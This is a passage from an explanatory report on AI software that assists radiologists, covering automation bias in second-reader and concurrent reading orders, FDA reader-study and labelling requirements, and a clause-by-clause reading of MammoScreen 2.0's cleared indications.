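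Second-reader software is not equivalent to double reading, although a hospital could mistake one for the other. In double reading, a second person reads the images, typically without having seen the first person's answer, and disagreements go to arbitration. With second-reader software, the radiologist who made the first reading also decides whether to accept the software's marks. If she dismisses a mark on a nodule, no one arbitrates, and there may be no record of the disagreement.

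Researchers sometimes use the term differently. In the double-reading experiment mentioned above, the second readers were four radiologists, who reviewed mammograms from 220 women after seeing the marks of a first reader, either a colleague or AI. Comparing products or studies therefore requires knowing who reads second and whether that reader can see what the first one found.

### How output sways a reader

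Every assisted reading order depends on the clinician's ability to reject bad output. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and ignore information that contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation.

In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast imaging findings. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed a new AI product had produced the ratings, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust in the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

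*Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the results by experience. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones.

These alarming gaps overstate the harm of bad advice because they compare mammograms read with good advice to mammograms read with bad advice, so part of each gap is the help radiologists got from the good advice. An unaided reading of the same mammograms would have separated that help from the harm. The conditions were also close to a worst case, because the radiologists saw ten correct suggestions in a row before a set in which 30% were wrong. The experiment is good evidence that radiologists can follow wrong advice on a large scale, but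 it doesn't reliably measure how often they do so at work.

*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites more direct signs of harm. In an earlier study, wrong CADe prompts led readers to miss cancers that they had read correctly without the software. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, people wrote all the advice but some of it was labeled as coming from AI, and bad advice lowered accuracy whichever label it had. The problem may therefore have less to do with automation than with seeing another answer before settling on one's own.

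More recent studies with real software or more realistic error rates show smaller effects. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists read 20 brain scans twice, once with commercial AI software and once without, at least four weeks apart. The software marked at least one false finding on half the scans. These false findings made the radiologists more suspicious that an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery) was present, and inexperienced radiologists recommended more intensive follow-up. That could lead to extra scans and months of worry over a normal artery.

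*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, found that AI improved performance in general and that automation bias in its purest form occurred in about 7% of cases. Contrary to the researchers' expectation, time pressure did not make this bias more frequent, although they had few cases to judge from. Time pressure did appear to make the resulting errors worse. This is relevant to radiology, where the long worklists that make software attractive also leave less time to question it.

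*Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation*, from March 2026, found that a concurrent reader made little difference. The researchers measured how consistently each radiologist scored the scans. Their measure, kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and it was 0.584 with the software and 0.573 without. Residents gave higher overall likelihood scores with the software's help, but this had no significant effect on the categories they assigned.

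In these studies, less experienced readers are generally the most easily swayed. They also stand to gain the most from good software, so a hospital cannot solve the problem by reserving the tool for its experts.

### Whether an unaided first reading protects accuracy

The argument for the second-reader order is that a radiologist who has already committed to an answer will be harder to mislead. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's output together with the X-ray. The other eight had to enter provisional answers before they could see the output, and could then revise them.

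Participants who saw the AI's output from the start agreed with its flags 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who gave their own answer before seeing it. Both rates were too high, since only 52% of the flags were correct.

The flag itself seemed to strongly influence what participants reported. The AI flagged a finding if its confidence was at least 60%, so a finding at 59% and one at 61% were almost equally likely to be real. Participants who saw the output at once reported 20% of the findings just below the cut-off and 48% of those just above it. Those who answered before seeing it showed a smaller increase, from 25% to 40%.

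Reading first therefore reduced the influence of the AI's good advice as well as its bad advice. Fogliato and colleagues looked separately at findings on which they expected experts to agree, where the right answer is clearest. When the AI was correct, participants who saw its output immediately were right 96% of the time, and those who answered first were right 94% of the time. When the AI was wrong, the figures were 62% and 66%. Based on these figures, showing the output immediately gives better overall accuracy if the AI is right more than about 67% of the time. This is a rough calculation from small differences, and it treats a missed finding and a false alarm as equally bad. But it suggests that an unaided first reading is most valuable where the software is often wrong, for example on a type of patient or scanner that its maker never tested.

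The participants who answered first also hardly ever changed their minds. They revised only 70 of their 10,560 answers, so the AI could do little to help or harm their accuracy. Those 70 were about 5% of the cases in which they had disagreed with the AI. Keeping their original answer was often a mistake. Every answer was a yes or a no, so one side was right in each disagreement, and the overall accuracy figures (94% for the AI and 90% for this group) imply that the AI was right in roughly two-thirds of the disagreements that remained.

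Clinicians do sometimes change their judgments in response to a second reader. The 19 radiologists in the QuantX study became more accurate on average after seeing its output, even though their first answers had been locked. This may be because they were estimating how likely a lesion was to be malignant, and it is easier to move an estimate from 40% to 55% than to change a no to a yes.

*Who Goes First?* is a small study of dogs, and several of its differences are only weakly significant. Overall accuracy was 91% in one group and 90% in the other. Few other studies compare the two orders directly. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* (Singh, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) reviewed seven studies of lung nodules on CT, only one of which gave sensitivity figures for both orders. In the five second-reader studies, sensitivity ranged from 21% to just over 73%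 unaided and from 38% to 86% aided. In the three concurrent studies, it was 64–72% unaided and 80–84% aided. Software helped in both orders, but unaided sensitivity varied too much for these figures to show which order helped more.

The gains came with more false positives in four of the five studies that counted them, an increase of 0.05 to 1.86 per scan. *Software using artificial intelligence for nodule and cancer detection*, a 2024 review of lung cancer screening, shows a similar trade-off for concurrent readers used by trained radiologists. For nodules large enough to act on, sensitivity rose by 5 to 13 percentage points and specificity fell by 3 to 6. The dentists who tested Overjet's software also became more sensitive and less specific. Nobody has shown convincingly that a second-reader order would have avoided these false alarms.

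### When the first reading is not really unaided

A radiologist can follow the second-reader protocol exactly and still see the AI's result before reading the images. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes this in the German screening programme, where the worklist showed the AI's "normal" tags before anyone opened the mammograms. Some radiologists read all the "normal" examinations in the viewer with AI support, then switched to other software for the rest. One practical reason was that difficult cases were easier to discuss with colleagues if everyone used the same viewer. The researchers had to change their analysis plan because the AI's prediction was influencing which examinations radiologists read with AI.

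An American hospital could create the same problem by combining two cleared products, such as triage software for pneumothorax and a second reader that marks pneumothorax on the same X-rays. The radiologist would start her supposedly unaided reading already knowing whether the triage software had flagged the X-ray as suspicious. Each product might still comply with its own label. But if the maker tested the second reader on radiologists working without triage software, the results do not describe how it is used at this hospital.

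### Time, and the move to concurrent labels

A second reader takes extra time almost by definition, since the radiologist does a full reading and then looks again. Singh and colleagues estimated the increase at 77.5 seconds per CT scan, based on three studies. For a radiologist who reads 40 chest CTs a day, that would add about 50 minutes. For concurrent readers, they found a saving of 11.4 seconds, based on two studies. Neither result is statistically significant. The confidence interval for second readers runs from a saving of 57.5 seconds to an increase of 212.6 seconds, and the one for concurrent readers runs from a saving of about eight minutes to an increase of about eight minutes.

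Individual experiments disagree about whether the software saves time, even on similar tasks. In Kim and colleagues' aneurysm study, average reading time fell from 179.4 to 136.0 seconds with the software. In *Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection* (2025), median reading time rose for both readers, from 107 to 122 seconds for the junior one and from 89 to 103 for the senior. Fogliato and colleagues found no difference in time between participants who saw the output immediately and those who gave a provisional answer first. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray. The researchers had expected the provisional answers to slow people down, and suggest that participants who saw the output immediately may have spent longer thinking about it.

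Despite this mixed evidence, concurrent reading has become common. Vara, a Berlin company that sells AI for mammography, says that almost all modern breast AI both marks and grades findings, and that these products run concurrently with the radiologist. Seven of the eight studies of assisted reading in the lung screening review used software concurrently. However, the Japanese review of breast imaging still describes many approved products as second readers.

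Makers have not explained in detail why they build concurrent readers, but some reasons are easy to guess. Hospitals short of radiologists want to save time, which is hard to promise with a product that starts work after the radiologist has finished. Software has also improved. Vara describes false positives as the recurring problem of early CADe products, and radiologists will more readily tolerate marks from the outset if most of them are worth looking at. Once the FDA has cleared one concurrent reader, later companies can cite it as a predicate, as Overjet did with a dental product called DTX Studio Clinic 3.0.

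A concurrent label is also easier to obey. It allows a radiologist to look at the software's marks before finishing her own read, which would break the protocol under a second-reader label. The maker has to test the software under those conditions, so the evidence is closer to what happens on a busy day. But the radiologist no longer records her own opinion before seeing the marks, so if she misses a nodule, it is much harder to work out afterwards whether the software influenced her.

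## The reader study behind a clearance

To sell CADe software, a company must normally show that clinicians read more accurately with it than without it. The special controls in 892.2070 require test results showing that the device "improves reader performance in the intended use population" when clinicians follow the instructions. The CADx regulation, 892.2060, has the same requirement. Passing therefore depends on whether the software catches abnormalities that radiologists tend to overlook and whether they act on its marks, as well as on the algorithm's overall accuracy.

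The usual evidence is a multiple-reader, multiple-case (MRMC) reader study. In a fully crossed study, every reader interprets every case, which gives the most statistical power for a given number of cases. The FDA recommends an MRMC study in its September 2022 guidance on CADe devices. The guidance is not binding, but RAPS notes that health authorities often expect the fully crossed design.

### Choosing the cases

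Including every consecutive patient who meets the entry criteria at each hospital is a straightforward way to get a representative sample, but it works badly when the disease is rare. If 0.5% of women who come for screening have breast cancer, 10,000 consecutive mammograms will contain about 50 cancers, and each radiologist would have to read all 10,000 twice.

Companies therefore *enrich* the set with abnormal cases, which the FDA permits. They may also run a stress test, with a higher proportion of difficult cases than radiologists normally see. For example, a company testing software for colon polyps of all sizes could include more small ones. The FDA advises against choosing cases based on how the software performs on them, since a company could then fill the set with polyps it knows its software can find.

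The test cases must also be separate from those the company used to develop the software. Even then, if a company tries ten versions on the same 200 scans and submits the best one, that version's score is partly luck. If a company wants to reuse test cases, the FDA recommends drawing them at random from a growing database, limiting how often each can appear, and showing the developers only summary results.

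The study then needs a *reference standard* to establish which patients really had the disease. This can come from a biopsy, later scans or a panel of experts, who should not also be readers in the study. A company cannot simply leave out patients whose diagnosis nobody confirmed. Women with obviously normal mammograms rarely have biopsies, so a study of only biopsied women would exclude the easiest normal cases and make specificity look lower than it is.

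### Readers and the comparison

The readers should resemble the clinicians who will use the product. The FDA warns that a few readers with similar training, such as those from a single clinic, may not represent the rest. A company that recruited mostly junior radiologists, who tend to gain more from good software, might report an improvement that a department of specialists would not see.

Reader studies usually compare clinicians using the software with the same clinicians reading without it. For a second reader, the FDA also accepts double reading by two clinicians as a control, which would generally be a harder test. A radiologist who looks at an X-ray again may notice something new whether or not the software has marked it, so in a comparison with a single unaided reading, the benefit of the second look is attributed to the software. Double reading gives the control group a second look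 too, from another person. It also roughly doubles the cost of that group, which may be why companies would rather avoid it.

A company can also compare its software directly with the predicate, by having the same clinicians use both products on the same cases.

### Sequential and crossover designs

The study should follow the reading order on the label. For a second reader, the FDA gives the example of a *sequential* design, in which the radiologist records one answer before seeing the tool's output and another afterwards. Both readings can take place in one sitting, minutes apart, so the radiologist's mood, fatigue and general strictness hardly change between them. This makes a small effect easier to detect.

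In this design, a radiologist who knows that help is coming may put less effort into her first reading, or report less suspicion than she feels, which would exaggerate the improvement. The FDA suggests withholding the software's output in some randomly selected cases, and telling the radiologist so only after she has recorded her first answer, to give her a reason to take every first reading seriously.

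For a concurrent reader, the example is a *crossover* design. Suppose a radiologist has 300 scans. In the first session she reads 150 with the software and 150 without it. In the second she reads them all again, with the two halves swapped. If she is more alert in one session, this affects both conditions equally. The FDA recommends at least four weeks between sessions so that she forgets the images, and asks for supporting data if a company chooses a different gap. The wait adds random variation, because the same radiologist can judge the same scan differently a month later.

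Fujifilm supported its Synapse Lung Nodule AI with a crossover study, and the FDA (2026) issued a clearance letter for the product on 27 May. Innolitics' *Synapse Lung Nodule AI* reports that 15 radiologists read 300 chest CTs, 100 of them with nodules, which makes 9,000 readings if everyone read every scan both with and without the software. Fujifilm submitted the study even though the FDA classifies the product under regulation 892.2050, which does not require one.

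### Measuring the improvement

The FDA recommends a measure based on the ROC curve, such as the AUC, as part of the main analysis, with sensitivity and specificity as secondary measures. The AUC covers every cut-off, including ones that no radiologist would use. Sensitivity and specificity describe actual decisions, so the FDA wants readers to give both a suspicion score and an explicit decision, such as whether to recall the patient.

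An ordinary ROC analysis ignores location. If a radiologist correctly calls an X-ray abnormal but points to a harmless blood vessel instead of the nodule, she still gets full credit. Free-response ROC (FROC) analysis corrects this by plotting the share of abnormalities found against the number of false marks per case. The company must decide how close a mark has to be to an abnormality to count as a hit. A circle that overlaps the edge of a nodule might be a hit under one rule and a false mark under another, so the FDA wants the rule set before the study begins.

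The uncertainty in the result comes from both the readers and the cases. In a simplified model, the variance of the average improvement is:

variance = (reader variation ÷ number of readers) + (case variation ÷ number of cases) + (remaining variation ÷ number of readings)

If 20 radiologists all struggle with the same unusual tumour, the study has 20 readings of it but only one such tumour. Similarly, if a study has only three radiologists, adding thousands of cases cannot show whether the software would help a fourth. A confidence interval that treats every reading as independent is therefore usually too narrow. The FDA asks for intervals that account for variation in how much the software helps across readers and cases, and for variation in the reference standard where appropriate.

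### What the QuantX study found

QuantX, the breast MRI software, has an unusually informative public record, which Innolitics reproduces. In its sequential study, 19 radiologists read 111 cases, 54 with cancer and 57 without. The cases came from three institutions and included extra difficult ones. Eight of the radiologists had completed a breast imaging fellowship, and eight had no more than five years' experience of breast MRI. In the first reading, the radiologists already had colour maps and contrast curves from existing software, so the study measured what QuantX added to these tools.

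For each case, the radiologists estimated the likelihood of cancer and chose a BI-RADS category. The table shows sensitivity and specificity at two cut-offs, categories 3 and 4a. Category 3 means "probably benign" and usually leads to follow-up scans. Category 4a is the lowest category that usually leads to a biopsy.

| Measure | Without QuantX | With QuantX | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
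|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, smooth-curve method | 0.7055 | 0.7575 | +0.0520 (0.0022 to 0.1018) |
| AUC, trapezoidal method | 0.7090 | 0.7577 | +0.0487 (−0.0011 to 0.0985) |
| Sensitivity, category 3 or above | 90.4% | 94.2% | +3.8 points (0.8 to 7.4) |
| Specificity, category 3 or above | 28.6% | 27.6% | −1.0 points (−6.5 to 4.3) |
| Sensitivity, category 4a or above | 79.7% | 84.8% | +5.1 points (−0.9 to 10.9) |
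| Specificity, category 4a or above | 52.2% | 51.7% | −0.5 points (−7.3 to 6.0) |

At the lower cut-off, the average radiologist put about two more of the 54 cancers in category 3 or above. At the biopsy cut-off, the gain was nearly three cancers, but its confidence interval includes zero.

The statistical significance of the main result also depends on the method used to calculate it. The smooth-curve method gave a p-value of 0.0408, just under the conventional limit of 0.05, while the trapezoidal method, which joins the data points with straight lines, gave 0.0550. The company had planned to use both methods but had not specified which result would count if they disagreed. The FDA concluded that the study "marginally met the primary endpoint".

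The result was close enough for small decisions to matter. A twentieth radiologist had misunderstood the scale, rating confidence in the diagnosis instead of the likelihood of cancer, and the FDA agreed to exclude that reader's data. The exclusion was sensible, since those ratings could not measure what the study was testing, but nobody had planned it in advance. The FDA also noted that 13 cases came from an earlier reader study of a similar device and that the training materials gave readers an optimistic picture of the software's accuracy.

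QuantX alone had an AUC of 0.86 on the cases used to train it, but 0.75 on the study cases. Its AUC was 0.71 when it worked from the places where the study's radiologists had clicked, because the QI Score depends partly on the starting point. QuantX was therefore about as accurate as the unaided radiologists, but radiologists using it did better than either alone. The software may have detected things they missed, or they may have benefited from looking again. The study could not rule out the second explanation because it had no group that took a second look without QuantX.

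The FDA says in its guidance that a sequential design may confound the effect of the software with that of extra reading time when a study's reading conditions differ from those in the indications. The conditions in the QuantX study differed in this way.

### What Samsung disclosed

Samsung's public summary for Auto Lung Nodule Detection, which Innolitics also reproduces, is much less useful because it doesn't give the number of readers or X-rays, or any figures for AUC, sensitivity or specificity.

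The study used a sequential design, in which readers first marked suspicious areas on normal and abnormal chest X-rays and rated their confidence in each mark. They could then adjust those ratings after seeing the software's results. Samsung measured sensitivity, false marks per image and a location-based score called the JAFROC figure of merit. This score is roughly the chance that a reader rates a real nodule as more suspicious than anything they mark on a normal X-ray. According to the summary, all the readers' performances "increased with statistical significance".

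That statement does not give the size of the benefit. With enough readers and cases, finding one more nodule in every hundred could be statistically significant. FDA reviewers presumably saw the full results, but a hospital relying on the public summary cannot tell whether the improvement was large enough to justify the price.

*Deep convolutional neural network–based software improves radiologist detection of malignant lung nodules* (Sim, Chung and colleagues, 2020) compared radiologists' performance with and without the same product. The study used 800 X-rays from four centres, 600 with at least one malignant nodule and 200 normal, according to Health Imaging's *AI helps radiologists spot lung cancer on chest x-rays*. AuntMinnie's *Deep-learning algorithm bolsters lung cancer detection* reports that Samsung funded the study and that average sensitivity among the 12 radiologists rose from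 65.1% to 70.3% with the software. False positives fell. The nodules were 1 to 3 centimetres across, matching the range in the product's indications, but Samsung's summary does not identify this as the study the company submitted to the FDA.

### When a company can skip the reader study

The special controls for CADe allow "standalone tests, side-by-side comparisons, or a reader study, as applicable". A standalone test takes much less work, because the software can process thousands of images without people reading each one repeatedly. For Chest-CAD, a CADe product for chest X-rays, RAPS lists a standalone test on 20,000 X-rays and a crossover study in which 24 readers evaluated 238 cases. If all 24 had read the 20,000 X-rays both with and without the software, they would have made 960,000 readings.

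In its companion guidance on 510(k) submissions for CADe, the FDA explains when a standalone test may be enough. The company must run its software and the predicate on the same cases and score both the same way. The new software must beat the predicate on sensitivity or false marks without doing worse on the other, or have a better FROC curve. Its marks must also be reasonably consistent with the predicate's in location and extent.

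How much a second reader helps depends partly on which nodules it marks. Suppose two programs each find 80 of 100 nodules and make the same number of false marks, so their standalone figures are identical. The first could be very helpful if the 20 nodules it misses are ones that radiologists easily see, while the second may add almost nothing if it misses the 20 that radiologists also overlook.

A company can meet these conditions most easily when it updates its own product, because it has the old version. It may not have access to a competitor's software, and the FDA says it could be "extremely difficult" to show equivalence by comparing separate studies with different cases and scoring rules. The FDA is then likely to require a reader study. It is also likely to require one if the standalone results are worse than the predicate's, or if a change to the algorithm or the type of image raises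 clinical concerns.

When a direct comparison is impossible, the company can show that readers do significantly better with its software than without it, and then compare that result with a similar study of the predicate. This is weaker evidence, because two significant improvements can be very different in size. The comparison also depends on how much is known about the predicate. For qXR-LN, a second reader that marks lung nodules on chest X-rays, Innolitics describes a comparison with Samsung's product, the predicate whose public summary has no performance figures. qXR-LN also has to find smaller nodules, because the indications that the FDA reviewed start at 6 millimetres and Samsung's start at 10.

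Companies often submit both standalone testing and a reader study. According to Innolitics, InferRead Lung CT.AI found nodules about as well as its predicate in standalone testing. Its maker also had ten radiologists read 249 scans. With the tool, their AUC rose by 0.073 and they saved 23 seconds per scan. RAPS advises companies to do both tests for CADx.

For CADt, the company instead has to show that the software quickly picks out the right studies. RAPS describes a product that looks for signs of spinal compression fractures on chest X-rays. On 589 X-rays, 272 of them positive, its sensitivity was 89.3% and its specificity 89.0%, and it took 30 seconds to send a notification. These figures don't show how much sooner a radiologist would open the X-ray. If the worklist is nearly empty, the alert may save no time.

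### From a study population to a screening clinic

The *positive predictive value* (PPV) is the share of people with a positive result who actually have the disease. The formula includes the prevalence of the disease:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

In a study of 12 radiologists and 240 cases, the radiologists' AUC rose from 0.914 to 0.930 when they used Parascript AccuDetect, an older mammography product, according to Innolitics' *PARASCRIPT ACCUDETECT 6.1.0*. For decisions to recall the patient, sensitivity rose from 91.9% to 93.4% and specificity from 65.5% to 70.3%.

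The table applies the figures for readers using the software to two imaginary groups of 10,000 women. In the first group, half the women have cancer, as might happen in an enriched study. In the second, 0.5% have cancer.

| | Enriched group | Screening group |
|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer | 5,000 | 50 |
| Women with cancer recalled | 4,670 | 47 |
| Women without cancer recalled | 1,485 | 2,955 |
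| PPV | 75.9% | 1.6% |

Three out of four recalled women in the enriched group have cancer, compared with about one in 64 in the screening group. The FDA therefore warns that enrichment biases predictive values, and that a company can correct them only with a prevalence estimate from outside the study.

The screening figures are probably too pessimistic, because no clinic could sensibly recall 30% of healthy women. Radiologists in a study may recall patients more freely because they expect many cancers and know that no patient will undergo an unnecessary biopsy. The FDA calls the effect of expecting many cancers *context bias*. Because of it, sensitivity and specificity may also differ in the clinic.

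Prevalence also affects whether a trade-off is worth making. In another 510(k) summary that Innolitics reproduces, readers' sensitivity rose by 13.6 percentage points with the software, while their specificity fell by 7.1 points. Among 10,000 people, half of them with the disease, this would mean 680 more correct detections and 355 more false alarms. At a prevalence of 0.5%, it would mean about seven more detections and 706 more false alarms. The disease may be far more common among the product's real patients, but the example shows why a higher AUC in an enriched study is not enough to justify using software for screening.

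### Why the FDA accepts this evidence

An alternative is to test the software on real patients in a prospective trial. The FDA lists this as an option but says it may be impractical when a disease is rare, because the trial could need too many patients.

A reader study needs far fewer patients than a randomized trial because it can include extra cancers and have many radiologists read each case. Suppose a trial randomly assigned women to mammography screening with or without software, and the software raised sensitivity from 90.4% to 94.2%, the improvement seen with QuantX at its lower cut-off. By a rough calculation, the trial would need about 770 cancers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual level of significance. At a prevalence of 0.5%, that means screening roughly 300,000 women in total.

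When the same readers interpret the same cases with and without the software, the difference in accuracy is more reliable than either accuracy figure alone. Unusually hard cases lower accuracy in both conditions, so some of the distortion cancels out. But the FDA acknowledges that hard cases can still exaggerate the benefit if they are the ones on which the software helps most. It still encourages stress tests, which focus on difficult cases, because they provide evidence on important groups of patients and allow smaller studies.

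A well-run reader study can provide good evidence that the software helps clinicians tell abnormal cases from normal ones under the conditions tested. It cannot show how many more cancers a hospital will find, because that depends on the hospital's patients and how its radiologists behave when their decisions have consequences. The QuantX readers also had no earlier scans or patient histories, both of which can change a radiologist's mind about a lesion. Finding out whether an extra detection helps the patient requires following patients after the scan.

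The FDA accepted a marginal benefit for QuantX because it considered the risks minimal. It noted that the physician still makes the diagnosis and that the software was unlikely to make radiologists less accurate, although some might not improve significantly. The average results support this, but the study was too small to rule out harm. At the biopsy cut-off, the confidence interval included a fall in specificity of up to 7.3 percentage points, or about four more false alarms among the 57 patients without cancer.

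## What the label must say and how to read one

A reader study tests clinicians who follow the maker's instructions, so its results are a guide only for hospitals whose clinicians do the same. The special controls therefore cover the instructions as well as the testing. For CADe, CADx and CADe/x devices, the regulations on eCFR require the labelling to include operating instructions and seven other kinds of information. In the table, "manual" means the full instructions for use.

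| Information | What it must cover | Where a hospital can look |
|---|---|---|
| Patient population | The patients for whom the device is indicated | Indications form enclosed with the clearance letter, then the manual |
| Reading protocol | How and when the clinician should use the output | A word such as "concurrent" in the indications; the steps in the manual |
| User and training | Who should use the device and what training they need | 510(k) summary for the user; manual and course materials for the training |
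| Inputs and outputs | The images the software accepts and what it displays | Device description in the 510(k) summary, then the manual |
| Imaging hardware and protocols | Compatible scanners and ways of taking the images | Manual or the maker's compatibility list |
| Warnings and limitations | Situations in which the device may fail or do worse, such as poor images or certain groups of patients | Manual |
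| Performance summary | Test methods, cases, results and an analysis by subgroup | Main results in the 510(k) summary; the rest in the manual |

The three lists differ in small ways. Only the CADe/x rule explicitly requires the maker to explain how to interpret the output. CADx users would seem to need that explanation more, since a CADx product may show little besides a score. The CADx rule does require the maker to describe the output and supply detailed instructions. The CADe/x rule is also the only one that lists patient demographics, medical history and user experience as possible subgroups. The CADe and CADx rules list lesion and organ characteristics, disease stage and imaging equipment. All of these are examples, so the text alone does not require a CADe maker to report results by age or race.

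The CADt rule doesn't require the label to describe a reading protocol. That makes some sense, because the radiologist is supposed to read every study as usual. But a reading protocol would be the obvious place to warn clinicians against treating an alert, or the lack of one, as evidence about the diagnosis. Without one, the maker has to give that caution in the label's warnings or in the user training, which must cover "appropriate use protocols".

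The CADt rule requires the performance summary to include the statistical uncertainty of the results, for example as confidence intervals, while the labelling lists for CADe, CADx and CADe/x do not mention uncertainty.

Detection software that the FDA regulates as image processing, such as some programs that mark lung nodules on CT, has no labelling requirements written specifically for it. The general rules for prescription devices apply, but they are much less detailed than the rules for CADe. A hospital buying such a program may have to ask for subgroup results that a CADe maker must supply.

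### What the public record leaves out

The FDA's online database is the easiest place to start, but it does not usually contain the full label. An entry gives the product code, regulation and dates, and normally links to the clearance letter, the indications form and a summary written by the company. A separate regulation, 21 CFR 807.92, governs the summary, so a company can put a detailed subgroup analysis in its manual, as the special controls require, and publish none of it in the summary.

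Some makers post their manuals online. Hologic's *Image Analytics Package Inserts/IFUs* lists user guides and instructions for use, including a January 2026 guide to ImageChecker CAD 10.0, which shares its name with the first CADe product the FDA approved for mammograms. The page also lists DICOM conformance statements, which describe how software exchanges images with other systems. These do not replace a list of compatible scanners, because a scanner can send images in the right format even if the software's maker never tested the algorithm on similar images.

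If the manual is not online, a hospital should ask for it before signing a contract. The hospital needs the manual for the version it will install, since the indications can change between versions.

### The FDA's 2025 draft on AI labelling

In draft guidance issued in January 2025, the FDA proposed that makers of AI-enabled devices disclose much more (FDA, 2025). The labelling should state that the device uses AI, explain what the output means and describe the data used to develop and test the model. Makers should also give confidence intervals for all performance estimates and report performance across important subgroups, generally including those defined by patient characteristics, hospital site and the equipment that collected the data.

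The draft also covers limitations that are not serious enough for a formal warning. For example, if the development data included only a few patients with a rare form of a disease, the user may benefit from knowing this when the model suggests that form. Where a hospital can adjust the software's cut-off, the labelling should explain how a clinician can tell which setting is active. Otherwise, a radiologist who uses the same product at two hospitals might not know that a mark means strong suspicion at one and mild suspicion at the other.

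The FDA wants similar information in the public summary, including the size and source of the datasets and how the company kept test data separate from training data. It suggests, but does not require, a *model card*, a short description of a model's purpose, evidence and limits in a consistent format. The draft includes a made-up example, a program that screens electrocardiograms for "Disease X". Its summary lists a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 83% in 25,000 patients. It also gives the expected results for 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have the disease. The program would correctly flag about 168 of the 200 and wrongly flag about 136 of the other 800.

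The example also shows why the subgroup figures need confidence intervals, which the FDA left as placeholders. The example lists a sensitivity of 83.6% for Native Hawaiian and other Pacific Islander patients, who make up 0.3% of the study. That is about 75 people, only 15 of whom would have the disease at the study's overall rate. One more missed case would lower the sensitivity by nearly seven percentage points. A hospital that saw only the 83.6% might conclude that the program worked equally well for this group, even though the study barely tested the program on them.

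As of October 2026, the FDA had not finalised the draft. The FDA's notice announcing it, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), invited comments until 7 April 2025 and described the draft as "not final nor is it for implementation". The agency then put the final version on the B-list in its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, which is for documents it will publish if it has the resources. In April 2026, MedTech Dive reported that Michelle Tarver, who directs the FDA's device centre, still planned to issue it. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finalising it is now among the agency's top priorities for fiscal 2027.

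A final version of the draft would still only make recommendations, and a maker could meet the law another way. The special controls are binding but require less detail. For now, the draft is most useful to hospitals as a list of questions to ask a vendor.

### MammoScreen 2.0, clause by clause

MammoScreen 2.0, made by the French company Therapixel, analyzes mammograms for signs of breast cancer. The FDA cleared it as a CADe/x device on 26 November 2021 (K211541). Innolitics' *MammoScreen 2.0* reproduces the clearance letter, the indications and the public summary. Newer versions exist, including one that FDA's *MammoScreen® (5)* lists as cleared on 26 June 2026, so what follows applies only to version 2.0.

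The indications begin by describing the software as a "concurrent reading aid", so a radiologist may look at the output before she finishes her own reading, though she can choose to finish first. The output appears on a separate screen beside the reading monitors, so she would have to make some effort to ignore it. The word "aid" means she still has to read the mammogram, and the summary adds that the software does not replace a physician's review or clinical judgement.

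The intended users are "interpreting physicians", whom the summary describes as physicians qualified to read screening mammograms. The word "radiologist" does not appear in the indications. A technologist or a family doctor without those qualifications is not an intended user. All the readers in Therapixel's studies were certified by the American Board of Radiology, so the evidence does not show how much the software helps other physicians who may qualify.

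The software is for "screening FFDM and DBT". FFDM is full-field digital mammography, the ordinary two-dimensional kind, and DBT is digital breast tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional picture from X-rays taken at several angles. A woman doesn't need both, despite the "and". The summary uses "or" elsewhere, and the device description says the software can process either.

"Screening" is a more important restriction because it excludes a diagnostic mammogram for a woman who has found a lump, although the images may look much the same. The software processes the four standard views, two of each breast. The public summary does not cover how the software handles breast implants or a missing view, for example after a mastectomy. A clinic would need to check the manual for both.

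The intended patients are "women undergoing screening mammography". This excludes men, who can also get breast cancer, and, in practice, children. The summary gives no minimum age. Innolitics' page lists the age range as "All", but that database entry does not extend the indications. A 28-year-old who has screening mammograms because of her family history fits the wording, but the summary does not show whether the studies included anyone like her.

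The images must come from "compatible mammography systems", but neither the indications nor the summary lists them. Therapixel tested the original MammoScreen on images from Hologic and GE machines, according to an overview on Innolitics, but this does not establish which makes and models are compatible with version 2.0. A hospital can confirm compatibility only through the manual or the company, and it should check again whenever it replaces a mammography machine.

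The software marks findings and scores each one from 1 to 10. Each breast gets the highest score of any finding in it, and the higher of the two breast scores is the level of suspicion for the whole mammogram. If the software scores two findings in the right breast 3 and 7 and one in the left breast 4, the right breast gets a 7, the left a 4 and the mammogram a 7. Three findings scored 6 would give a lower overall score than one finding scored 7. The summary does not give the chance of cancer at each score, so a radiologist should not read a 7 as a 70% chance of cancer.

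The software may also detect findings that it does not mark by default. According to the summary for the original version, it initially marks only findings that score 5 or more, and the user "shall also review findings with score of 4 or lower". The summary for version 2.0 omits this instruction, though it describes the overall design as unchanged. A radiologist who relied on the newer summary might assume that an unmarked mammogram had no findings. She should check whether the manual still includes the instruction.

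The findings "could be soft tissue lesions or calcifications", which are small deposits of calcium. The indications do not include marks for other signs radiologists look for, such as thickened skin. They also do not mention earlier mammograms, which radiologists use to check for changes, so with version 2.0 that comparison appears to be entirely the radiologist's job. The indications for MammoScreen 4 on Innolitics do allow the software to use earlier examinations.

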